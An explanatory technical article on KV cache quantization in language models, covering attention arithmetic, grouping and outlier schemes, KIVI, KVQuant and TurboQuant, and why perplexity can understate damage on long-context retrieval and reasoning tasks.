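# Does KV cache quantization change how a language model behaves, and how is that checked?

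## What the cache stores and what happens when it is stored in fewer bits

KV cache quantization reduces the memory that a large language model uses while it generates text. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token it reads numbers it computed from all the previous tokens. The key-value cache, or KV cache, stores these numbers. Each number normally takes 16 bits, in FP16 or BF16 format. Quantization rounds the numbers to a small set of levels so that each fits in 8, 4 or even 2 bits. The memory saving is easy to calculate, but the effect on the model's answers is much harder to predict, because the rounding errors pass through many further computations before the model produces a word, and most checks cover only part of that path.

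### Attention and the cache

Keys and values belong to attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side. Within a head the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, it compares that token's query q with the key k of each token j so far and obtains a score:

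s_j = q · k_j / √d

Here q · k_j is the dot product and d is the number of coordinates, or channels, in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors, o = Σ_j p_j v_j, where the p_j are the attention weights. With two tokens and scores of 2.0 and 1.65, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41.

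A token's key and value stay the same for the rest of the text, while the model uses its query only once. Storing the keys and values therefore means the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step, as *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model computes keys and values for all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores them in the cache. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each step adds an entry to the cache and reads all the existing ones.

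*KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2-bit cache in which prefill still passes the exact keys and values from layer to layer and rounds only the copies kept for later. AWS's *KV Cache Quantization*, a design document for the company's version of the serving program vLLM, describes the same arrangement for 8-bit caches. In such a system, prefill produces the first token of the answer from the exact values, so rounding the prompt's cache cannot alter that token. A benchmark that scores a whole text in one parallel pass would also show no difference from the baseline (the same model with a 16-bit cache) unless the testers inserted the rounding themselves.

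### How much memory is at stake

For standard attention the cache grows by a fixed amount with each token:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many quantization experiments use, has 32 layers and 32 query heads. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, a design Meta chose partly to keep the cache small. *CompKV* (2026) lists a head dimension of 128 and a maximum context of 131,072 tokens. With each number stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. A full context takes 16 GiB, about as much as the model's weights. An 8-bit format halves these figures to 64 KiB and 8 GiB.

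All users of a machine share the same weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Liu and colleagues cite OPT-175B, an older model with 175 billion parameters. With 512 simultaneous requests of only 544 tokens each, its cache took up 1.2 TB, 3.8 times as much memory as the weights. The processor also has to load the cache from memory for every token it generates, so a smaller cache can speed up generation as well as make room for more users.

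Newer architectures depart from the formula. Sebastian Raschka calculates that Qwen3 8B, which uses standard attention, adds 144 KiB to the cache per token. He calculates that DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, adds only 68.6 KiB, because it stores a compressed vector from which it can derive both keys and values.

Quantization changes only the last factor of the formula, the bytes per number, so every token remains available, with less precise keys and values. Eviction is a different kind of compression that deletes tokens from the cache. An evicted token has an attention weight of exactly zero from then on, even for later queries that would have matched it.

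Weight quantization rounds the model's parameters, which are the same for every prompt, so engineers can do it once, in advance, and spend hours correcting the errors. The cache, by contrast, does not exist until a prompt arrives, and it keeps growing. Liu and colleagues therefore ruled out the optimization-based methods used in weight quantization and simply rounded each value to the nearest level. Deployed systems often combine several kinds of compression, so a comparison isolates the effect of cache quantization only if nothing else differs from the baseline.

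### Rounding, and what an outlier does to it

To round a block of numbers X to B bits, Liu and colleagues use the block's minimum as a zero point z and divide its range into equal steps of size s, the scale:

z = min X,  s = (max X − min X) / (2^B − 1)

code = round((X − z) / s),  recovered value = code × s + z

The cache stores the codes, plus one z and one s per block. This rounding is asymmetric, meaning the grid need not be centred on zero.

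With 4 bits per coordinate, the key vector (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 12.0) is stored using 16 evenly spaced levels from −0.5 to 12.0. The step between levels is 12.5 / 15 = 0.83. The first coordinate, 0.2, is 0.7 above the minimum, or 0.84 steps, so it rounds to code 1 and is read back as 0.33. The 0.9 is read back as 1.17. The minimum and maximum are read back exactly.

Without the 12.0, the range is only 1.4 and the step shrinks to 0.093. Although 0.2 falls exactly halfway between two levels, where the rounding error is largest, it still comes back as 0.247. At 2 bits, with the 12.0 restored, there are four levels and the step is 4.17, so 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 all become −0.5.

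| Original | 4-bit, with the outlier | 4-bit, without it | FP8 (E4M3), scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.167 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 12.0 | 12.0 | – | 12.0 |

Which numbers share a scale therefore matters as much as the number of bits. Gong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Low-bit Large Language Models*, distinguish several arrangements. A per-tensor scale covers a whole array of keys or values. It takes almost no space to store, but a single outlier makes the grid coarser for every number in the array. A per-token scale covers one token's vector, as in the example above. A per-channel scale covers one coordinate across many tokens, which helps if the large values always sit in the same coordinate, as they tend to in keys. Grouped scales split any of these into smaller blocks, often of 32 or 128 numbers.

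Smaller blocks use more memory. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for every 32 numbers add one bit per number, so a "2-bit" cache with blocks of 32 actually uses 3 bits per number. With blocks of 128, they add a quarter of a bit. Many methods also keep the first and the most recent tokens in 16 bits. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization*, use blocks of 128, keep 320 tokens unrounded and report that the cache actually uses 2.32 bits per number at a context of 64,000 tokens.

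The 8-bit caches now common in serving systems mostly use floating-point formats, whose levels are not evenly spaced. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic et al., 2022) specifies two such formats, each with a sign bit. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits, 3 fraction bits and a maximum of 448. E5M2 has 5 exponent bits, 2 fraction bits and a maximum of 57,344. E4M3 has eight levels between 1 and 2, eight more between 2 and 4, and eight more for each further doubling, so the error grows with the number but stays within about 6% of it, except for values very close to zero. For E5M2 the limit is about 11%. A large neighbouring value does not increase the error here, as the last column of the table shows.

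FP8 still needs a scale to fit the data into the format's range. The usual method multiplies the tensor so that its largest magnitude equals the largest number the format can represent. According to its documentation, *Quantized KV Cache*, vLLM can use one scale per tensor or one per attention head, and it sets every scale to 1.0 without calibration. AWS recommends setting the scales to 1.0 only for debugging.

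A system can store the cache in FP8 without computing attention in FP8. AWS's version converts the cached numbers back to BF16 before computing attention. In vLLM, one widely used attention backend also rounds the queries and computes in FP8. Both steps can make its results differ from the baseline, separately from any effect of storing the cache in FP8.

### Why keys and values fail differently

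An error in a key affects the model through the token's attention score, s. The token's weight before normalization is exp(s), so if rounding changes the score by δ, it multiplies that weight by e^δ.

Suppose the key in the example is scored against the query (3, 0, 3, 0). With four channels, the true score is (0.6 + 2.7) / 2 = 1.65. The key recovered from 4 bits gives 2.25, so δ is 0.6 and the token's unnormalized weight rises by a factor of 1.82. If the only other token has a score of 2.0, the first token's share of the attention rises from 0.41 to 0.56, and it now gets more attention than the other token. With the finer grid of the three-number block, δ would be 0.07 and the order would not change. With the query (0, 3, 0, 3), the same rounded key would cause no error, because that query has zeros at the coordinates that rounding changed.

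Value errors enter after the softmax. If the same four numbers formed a value vector and the token had a weight of 0.05, rounding would shift the head's output by at most 0.013 in any coordinate. Errors from different tokens also tend to cancel. *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* (2026) gives a rate of 1/√S for this cancellation over S tokens when the errors have zero mean, and contrasts it with keys, where one wrong score can give nearly all the weight to the wrong token. The averaging helps only when attention is spread out, because a head that puts all its weight on one token passes on that token's value error in full.

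Yun and colleagues write the two effects as an exact sum. With Δp the change in the attention weights, Δv the change in the values and p̃ the weights computed from the quantized keys, the error in a head's output is

Δo = Σ_j Δp_j v_j + Σ_j p̃_j Δv_j

The first term comes from the keys. The second comes from the values, but its weights also depend on the quantized keys. Designers often give keys more bits for this reason. *D-Quant* (2026), for example, found keys more sensitive than values and gives them a larger share of the storage.

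### From storage error to finished answer

Between a rounded number and a changed answer lie several steps, and each of them can absorb an error or enlarge it.

| Stage | Common measurements |
|---|---|
| Stored keys and values | Reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference |
| Attention output | Distance between outputs, or between attention weights |
| Next-token probabilities | Perplexity, KL divergence, total variation |
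| Chosen token | Share of positions where the top token differs |
| Finished answer | Benchmark accuracy, retrieval score, refusal rate |

Reconstruction error takes the least compute to measure, but it is the least direct test of whether the model's behavior changes. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Ruiz Williams (2026) points out in *HeadQ* that this can make the reconstruction error arbitrarily large without changing attention.

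Ruiz Williams also measured how well the error predicts damage in practice, on six models from GPT-2 to Mistral 7B. The damage measure was the KL divergence between the original and the altered attention weights. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and for small score errors δ it is roughly half their weighted variance:

KL ≈ ½ Σ_j p_j (δ_j − δ̄)²,  where δ̄ = Σ_i p_i δ_i

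The mean squared error of the keys ranked the damage poorly, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.38, where 1 would mean an identical order. The variance formula scored above 0.99 on five models and 0.70 on Pythia-160M, where the errors were often large enough to change which token received the most attention. The high scores are not very surprising, since the formula approximates the quantity it was used to predict. The main finding is the poor ranking by mean squared error, though it concerns attention inside mostly small models, not the text they generated.

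Results from Yun and colleagues suggest that how much reasoning ability a model loses depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. They started from QuaRot, an existing method that rotates the vectors before rounding to spread outliers over all the channels. With a 2-bit QuaRot cache, Qwen3-8B solved 17.3% of the competition problems in the AIME25 mathematics benchmark. The researchers then subtracted the average key and tuned the rotations to minimize the error in the attention output rather than in the cache. The score rose to 66.7%, against 68.0% for the baseline, with no increase in storage.

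Attention error is still a local measure, taken at one layer. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that a token with almost no attention weight can be rounded coarsely without affecting the output. This holds for the current query, but the system has to round the token before later queries arrive, and one of them may depend on that token.

Perplexity, the most widely reported measure, belongs to the next stage. The model reads a fixed text, and at each position the tester records the probability P that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

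perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

A perplexity of 4 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens, so lower is better. To make the test use the quantized cache, *WUSH-KV* (2026) feeds text through the model in chunks of 16 tokens, so that later chunks read what earlier ones stored. Two rival 2-bit methods scored 10.51 and 13.74 on Qwen3-8B, a clear difference. But each sequence was only 2,048 tokens long, and the test kept the first 16 tokens and at least the 128 most recent ones in full precision, so it could not have revealed problems with long documents.

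The formula's larger weakness is that it averages over tokens. If the model's probability for one token in a 100-token passage, such as a name it has to recall, falls from 0.5 to 0.005, perplexity rises by about 5%. It rises by the same amount if every token loses about 4.5% of its probability, which hardly any reader would notice. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found a similar mismatch. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. That study rounded activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, so its figures do not apply directly to caches, but averaging has the same weakness whatever the source of error.

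A change in probabilities does not always change which token the model picks. If the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny error can change its choice when the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39, but the error would have to be very large if they were 0.90 and 0.05. Perplexity does not measure these changes in choice, because each position is scored on the original text regardless of what the model would have picked. This practice, called teacher forcing, keeps the comparison clean by giving both models the same preceding tokens. It also leaves out what happens in use, where a different token becomes part of the text, its key and value enter the cache, and everything after it may change.

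Only free generation covers the whole path, but its results can be hard to interpret. Some altered tokens are harmless synonyms, while others turn a correct solution into a wrong one or a refusal into compliance. Total scores can hide these changes, because accuracy stays the same if five answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and five others go from wrong to right. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of quantized weights, therefore treats such changes as a separate question from average accuracy. Detecting them requires a paired test, which compares the two versions prompt by prompt.

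Sampling adds noise too. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, the unquantized Qwen3-4B-Thinking model averaged 78% on AIME24 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If quantizing the cache lowered accuracy by two or three points, the drop would be hard to detect in results like these.

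## KIVI and KVQuant: the perplexity evidence for 2-bit to 4-bit caches

In early 2024 two research groups independently found ways to shrink the cache to between 2 and 4 bits per number with little visible loss. Liu and colleagues developed KIVI, and *KVQuant* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2024) described a method based on the same observation about keys. Earlier systems such as FlexGen had given each token its own scales for both keys and values. With that approach, Llama-2-13B kept its baseline score of about 66% at 4 bits on CoQA, a test of questions about a short passage, but fell to 53% at 2 bits. Both groups recovered most of the losses like this by changing which numbers share a scale. Their evidence came mainly from perplexity and from tasks with fairly short answers.

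### Why keys and values need different groupings

Liu and colleagues plotted the cached keys and values of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B at several layers. In the keys, the same few channels held very large numbers from token to token. The values had no obvious pattern of this kind.

A per-token scale therefore puts the large channels and the ordinary ones on one grid, as with the 12.0 in the earlier example. Suppose that channel holds 11.6, 12.0 and 12.3 for three successive tokens. If these values share a scale, they span only 0.7, so even a 2-bit grid has steps of about 0.23. The ordinary channels then get their own narrow grids.

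For values the choice is less obvious. The table gives relative errors on Llama-2-13B, averaged over all layers and heads.

| Error measured | One scale per token | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Stored keys | 13.67 | 4.55 |
| Attention weights computed from those keys | 47.00 | 9.60 |
| Stored values | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Attention output computed from those values | 3.55 | 49.89 |

For keys, the same grouping gives lower reconstruction error and lower attention error. For values, per-channel scales give slightly lower reconstruction error than per-token scales, but about 14 times the error in the attention output. Comparing only reconstruction error would therefore lead to the wrong grouping for values. With 2-bit per-channel values, Llama-2-13B scored below 3% on CoQA.

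Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention concentrating on a few tokens. For example, a token might have an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 in some channel. If it shares a 2-bit scale with tokens ranging from −1 to 1, the nearest level is 0.33, and the head's output is off by 0.29. If the token has its own scale, with values from −0.02 to 0.02, that error is at most 0.006. Reconstruction error doesn't reflect this difference because it weights every token equally.

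### How KIVI handles each token

KIVI rounds keys per channel and values per token. It can round each token's values as soon as they arrive, because their scales depend only on that token. A per-channel key scale covers several tokens, so KIVI has to wait for enough tokens before it can round their keys.

During prefill, KIVI divides the prompt's keys into groups of 32 tokens and computes a zero point and a scale for each channel within each group. Keys left over after the last full block of 128 tokens stay in a 16-bit buffer, and each key produced during decoding joins them. When the buffer reaches 128 tokens, KIVI rounds all of them and empties it, so on average about 64 recent keys are unrounded. For values, KIVI keeps the 128 most recent tokens unrounded. Each new token pushes out the oldest one, whose values KIVI then rounds in groups of 32 channels. To compute attention, KIVI dequantizes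 the rounded part of the cache and combines it with the unrounded part.

The researchers first tested the grouping with every token rounded, then tested KIVI itself, which leaves recent tokens unrounded. The table shows percent accuracy on CoQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model solves in writing.

| Model | CoQA, 16-bit | CoQA, all tokens 2-bit | CoQA, KIVI 2-bit | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, all tokens 2-bit | GSM8K, KIVI 2-bit |
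|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 13.5 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.4 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 22.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 59.8 | 43.9 | 57.5 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 61.7 | 66.4 | 38.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 |

When the cache was rounded for every token, Llama-2-13B lost 4% of its CoQA score but 46% of its GSM8K score. A CoQA answer is a few words long, whereas a solution to a GSM8K math problem depends on several earlier steps. Keeping recent tokens exact recovered most of the loss, and Liu and colleagues call this window of exact tokens crucial for hard tasks. It is unclear how long the window has to be, since Llama-2-13B scored 20.6% with 32 tokens and 20.8% with 128, but did worst with 64.

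The remaining 1.9-point drop on Llama-2-13B is a net loss of 25 correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. On a third test, TruthfulQA, which compares the wording of answers with reference answers, the 2-bit cache raised Llama-2-7B's score from 30.8 to 34.0. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model more truthful, so this score can evidently change by three points for reasons unrelated to quality.

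Liu and colleagues left out multiple-choice tests such as MMLU because those tests are scored from the probabilities of the first generated token, which KIVI leaves unchanged.

### What KVQuant adds

Hooper and colleagues also used per-channel keys and per-token values. They measured how each step in their method changed the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with a 3-bit cache on Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-2. The baseline was 5.68. Evenly spaced 3-bit levels with per-token scales gave 10.87. Switching the keys to per-channel scales lowered this to 7.05, but switching the values too raised it to 223.

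The next change concerns the position of each token. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which encodes position by rotating pairs of channels in every query and key. For a token at position n, a pair (x₁, x₂) becomes

(x₁ cos nθ − x₂ sin nθ,  x₁ sin nθ + x₂ cos nθ)

where θ differs from pair to pair. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If it starts as (12.0, 0.2) at position 0, the same numbers at position 1 come out as (6.3, 10.2). A large value that would have stayed in one channel now moves back and forth between two, and both need a wide grid. KVQuant therefore rounds and stores the keys before the rotation and applies the rotation each time it reads them. Perplexity fell from 7.05 to 6.23.

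The benefit of rounding before the rotation depends on using per-channel scales. With per-token scales, rounding before the rotation gave a perplexity of 14.68, worse than the 10.87 from rounding after it. This is because the rotation sometimes shifts part of an outlier's magnitude to the smaller value it is paired with, which narrows the token's range.

KVQuant also drops the evenly spaced grid. Before deployment, it runs a few sample texts through the model and chooses, for each layer, the levels that minimize

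Σ_i F_i (A_i − Q(A_i))²

Here A_i is a cached number, Q(A_i) its rounded version, and F_i an estimate of how strongly a change in that number affects the model's loss. Weighting by F_i puts the levels closer together where errors matter more, which lowered perplexity to 5.94. When the researchers left out the weights and minimized the squared error alone, perplexity was 6.84, worse than with evenly spaced levels. As with the values in KIVI, choosing the method with the smaller average rounding error would have given a worse result.

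About 99% of the cached numbers lie in a small part of the total range. KVQuant stores the most extreme 1% separately in 16 bits and fits the grid to the rest. It identifies these outliers within each channel (for keys) or token (for values), since a number that is ordinary in one channel may be extreme in another. This gave a perplexity of 5.75, compared with 5.85 for a single threshold per layer. Each outlier needs 16 bits for the number and about 16 for its location, which adds an average of roughly 0.32 bits per cached number.

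KVQuant's last addition is to keep the first token of the text in 16 bits. Models tend to give this token a large attention weight whatever it means (an "attention sink"), so errors in it affect almost every later step. Keeping it in 16 bits made little difference for LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 16.63 to 7.04 in a 2-bit cache that did not store outliers separately.

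KIVI computes key scales after a group of tokens has accumulated, while KVQuant fixes them in advance using 16 passages of about 2,000 tokens from Wikitext-2's training set. Testing on Wikitext-2 could therefore have favored KVQuant, but results were similar on C4, a collection of web pages. On C4, LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose from 7.08 to 7.13 with a 3-bit cache and outliers stored separately.

### The perplexity results and how people read them

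The full comparison covered ten models. In the table, "plain" means evenly spaced levels with one scale per token, and the KVQuant rows include the protected first token.

| Cache | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 5.68 | 5.54 | 2.59 |
| Plain 4-bit | 5.98 | 7.89 | 14.03 |
| KVQuant 4-bit | 5.72 | 5.60 | 2.62 |
| Plain 3-bit | 10.87 | 125 | 158 |
| KVQuant 3-bit | 5.87 | 5.84 | 2.72 |
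| KVQuant 3-bit, 1% outliers | 5.75 | 5.64 | 2.63 |
| Plain 2-bit | 11,779 | 2,841 | 2,164 |
| KVQuant 2-bit | 7.23 | 7.04 | 3.49 |
| KVQuant 2-bit, 1% outliers | 6.01 | 6.04 | 2.82 |

Perplexity was good at detecting broken formats. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 11,779 is not far from that of random guessing.

The 4-bit rows show that results from one model may not carry over to another. Plain 4-bit rounding raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity by 5%, which many engineers would have accepted, but it made Llama-3-70B's more than five times as high, even though Llama-3-70B is the newer, larger and more capable model. Four bits were still enough for Llama-3-70B, because giving each group of 64 numbers its own scale brought its perplexity back to 2.66 with the same evenly spaced levels.

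KIVI cut peak memory, counting the model weights, by a factor of 2.6 and raised throughput by a factor of 2.35 to 3.47. Hooper and colleagues reported that a 3-bit cache raised perplexity by less than 0.1. In May 2024, Hugging Face's *Unlocking Longer Generation with Key-Value Cache Quantization* (2024) introduced cache quantization to users of the company's software and promised "minimal impact on quality". By August 2025, *XQuant* (2025) described per-channel keys, per-token values and rounding before RoPE as prior practice. The common reading was that 4-bit caches lost almost no quality and that 2-bit caches were usable with the right grouping, which was accurate for perplexity on ordinary text.

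### More bits for keys than for values

KIVI and KVQuant treat keys and values differently but give both the same number of bits. Hariri, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantize What Counts*, asked whether that is a good use of memory. Their argument starts from the matrices that produce the keys and values. The key matrix usually has the larger norm, so the keys tend to be larger numbers. For a matrix A rounded to b bits, the error obeys

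‖A − Â‖ ∝ 2^(−b) ‖A‖

Each additional bit halves the error, and at equal bits the larger matrix has the larger error. Keys should therefore get more bits.

On Llama-3.1-8B, 2-bit rounding gave a reconstruction error of 6.0 for keys and 0.19 for values. The researchers then compared two caches of equal size on GSM8K. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy was 75.2% with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, and 54.7% with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values. With eight examples, the first score rose to 77.0% and the second fell to 44.1%, perhaps because the longer prompt gave the model with 2-bit keys more tokens to confuse.

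In 2026 Hariri and colleagues reported the same comparison for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Storing keys more precisely than values gave higher accuracy at every size, with 87% against 76% for the largest model. On average, 4-bit keys with 2-bit values retained 98.3% of the accuracy of a cache with 4-bit keys and values, and used 25% less memory.

Here the choice with lower reconstruction error also did better on GSM8K, where the models wrote the solutions themselves. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the 2025 experiments used contexts of about 2,000 tokens and neither grouped the numbers nor treated outliers separately, the techniques that help keys most. Liu and colleagues found that per-channel scales reduced the relative error of keys to 4.55, almost the same as the 4.57 for values with per-token scales. A system that already groups its keys well may gain less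 from giving them extra bits.

### Long documents

*KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested KIVI and FlexGen's 4-bit format on long inputs. Several of the researchers had also worked on KIVI. They used LongBench, a collection of tasks such as question answering, summarization and code completion, and a retrieval test in which the model must find a seven-digit passkey hidden in essays of up to 20,480 words.

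At 4 bits, KIVI matched the baseline's LongBench average to within 0.1 points on all three models. At 2 bits the averages fell by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, but individual tasks lost much more, and the weak spot differed from model to model:

| Model and task | 16-bit | KIVI 4-bit | FlexGen 4-bit | KIVI 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, code completion | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| Mistral-7B, finding a described passage | 89.3 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
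| LongChat-7B, passkey retrieval | 96.3 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.3 |

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B matched their baselines on the passkey test even at 2 bits, but Yuan and colleagues noticed a flaw in the test. The prompt ends just before the passkey, so the model's first token, which the rounding cannot affect, already contains several of the passkey's digits, often three. When they lengthened the passkey to 64 digits, Llama-3-8B's score with the 2-bit cache dropped from 100% to 91%. With the longer passkey, the model had to read the rounded cache many times, and a single wrong digit made the answer wrong.

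Hooper and colleagues also reported evidence of damage that perplexity understated. They tested a version of Llama-2-7B trained for contexts of 32,000 tokens. With a 2-bit KVQuant cache and outliers stored separately, it found a passkey in at least 98% of trials at every length. On RULER, a harder set of retrieval, tracking and question-answering tasks, its average fell from 56.4 to 36.5, though at 3 bits it fell only to 53.7. On the RULER task of retrieving several values for one key, the 2-bit cache lowered its score from 56.0 to 16.7. The same 2-bit format had raised the perplexity of the original Llama-2-7B from 5.12 to 5.41, or about 6%. The two models are not identical, but that rise would hardly have suggested that a closely related model would lose about a third of its RULER score.

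RULER's answers are short, so these losses do not come from generating long outputs. They fit the averaging problem described earlier, because most words in a Wikipedia article are predictable from the preceding sentence or two, and only a few require the model to pick one exact item out of thousands of tokens.

### What teacher forcing leaves out

Hooper and colleagues computed perplexity with teacher forcing, which also limits the evidence. The model always reads the article's own words instead of its own output, so rounding errors cannot build up through the text. They can still build up within the network, since a disturbed attention output changes the keys and values that later layers compute.

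In a written solution, small changes in probability can change what the model writes while barely affecting perplexity. Suppose the correct next digit has a probability of 0.52 and a wrong one 0.44, and rounding changes these to 0.46 and 0.50. A model that always picks the most probable token now writes the wrong digit and continues its calculation from it. Under teacher forcing, the tester records the drop in the correct digit's probability, supplies that digit and moves on. Over a 200-token solution, this drop raises perplexity by 0.06%.

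Longer answers are more likely to contain a token changed by quantization. If rounding changed one token choice in 200, independently at each position, 37% of 200-token answers would contain no change, but almost every 5,000-token answer would contain at least one. Many changes would be harmless, and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes, so the fraction of wrong answers can't be derived from this rate or from perplexity. Measuring it requires having the model generate answers, as later researchers did when they ran both KIVI and KVQuant on long reasoning problems.

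Teacher-forced perplexity works well for choosing between cache formats, which is mainly how Hooper and colleagues used it. It involves no sampling, so even a difference of 0.1 on the same text reflects the cache and not chance, and it quickly identifies a format that has failed outright. A score close to the baseline is evidence only that the model still predicts that kind of text well when someone else writes it. A model can stop refusing harmful requests while its perplexity on Wikipedia articles stays near normal, because the articles contain no such requests.

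## TurboQuant: a bound on distortion tested on retrieval and reasoning

KIVI and KVQuant both rely on the observation that, in real keys, the same few channels hold most of the large numbers. TurboQuant, a method from Google, uses no information about the data, and a theorem limits its rounding error for any vector. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) designed it for both caches and vector database search, and reported in *TurboQuant* that a 3.5-bit cache scored as well as the baseline. Other researchers got much worse results when they tried settings near 3 bits on longer documents and longer reasoning.

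### Rotating before rounding

The algorithm divides a key or value by its length, stores the length separately, and multiplies the resulting unit vector by a rotation matrix, which it draws at random once and uses for every vector. The rotation spreads a large coordinate across all the coordinates, and it preserves dot products as long as the query is multiplied by the same matrix. For example, one rotation turns the earlier key (0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 12.0) into (6.3, −5.2, −6.6, 5.9) and the query (3, 0, 3, 0) into (3, 3, 0, 0). Their dot product is still 3.3.

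After a random rotation, each coordinate of a unit vector with d channels follows a known distribution, close to a normal distribution with variance 1/d, whatever the original vector. Zandieh and colleagues could therefore compute the best rounding levels in advance. At 2 bits these are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d, or about ±0.040 and ±0.133 for 128 channels. The cache stores the number of the nearest level for each coordinate. To read a vector back, the system looks up the levels and reverses the rotation. The method needs no sample texts and no scale for each block, and it can round each token's vectors as soon as the token arrives.

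These levels minimize the reconstruction error, but they make dot products too small on average. At 1 bit, the expected dot product is 2/π, or 64%, of the true one. In general, this ratio is one minus the mean squared error, which gives about 88% at 2 bits and 97% at 3 bits.

A second version of the algorithm removes this bias. It uses one bit fewer per coordinate for the rounding and computes the residual r, the difference between the unit vector and its rounded version x̂. It then multiplies r by a matrix S of random normal numbers and stores only the sign of each result, which takes one bit per coordinate. This step is the Quantized Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, or QJL. The recovered vector is

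x̃ = x̂ + (√(π/2) / d) · ‖r‖ · Sᵀ sign(S r)

Averaged over the random choices, its dot product with any query equals the true one.

### The upper and lower bounds

For a unit vector x and b bits per coordinate, Zandieh and colleagues give this limit for the first version:

E‖x − x̃‖² ≤ (√3 π / 2) · 4^(−b) ≈ 2.7 · 4^(−b)

Each additional bit divides the limit on expected error by four. TurboQuant also proves that no method can guarantee an expected error below 4^(−b) for every vector, so its own guarantee is within a factor of about 2.7 of the best possible.

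For the second version, the expected squared error of the dot product with a query y is at most

√3 π² · (‖y‖² / d) · 4^(−b)

The corresponding lower bound is (‖y‖² / d) · 4^(−b). The upper bound is about 17 times the lower bound, so the factor of 2.7 in the paper's abstract applies only to reconstruction error. The last column of the table assumes a query vector of length 1.

| Bits | Lower bound for any method | TurboQuant, calculated | TurboQuant, upper bound | Dot-product error with QJL |
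|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.57 / d |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.17 | 0.56 / d |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.18 / d |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.047 / d |

The lower bound applies to the vectors that are hardest to quantize. Real keys are easier because their large channels are predictable, and a method that exploits this could achieve distortion below the bound.

### The original quality claims

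Zandieh and colleagues tested cache quality with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text, and with LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with a more even spread of text lengths. On the needle-in-a-haystack test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a cache about a quarter of the normal size did as well as the baseline on texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens.

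| Cache | Bits | Average | Multi-document questions | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 50.06 | 45.16 | 26.55 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 | 45.31 | 26.00 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 | 44.96 | 24.80 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 | 45.70 | 26.47 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 | 37.99 | 27.16 |

The paper claims "absolute quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits and marginal degradation at 2.5 bits based on these results. The two averages are identical, but scores in the individual categories rose or fell slightly, and KIVI at 5 bits scored slightly above the baseline, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably due to chance.

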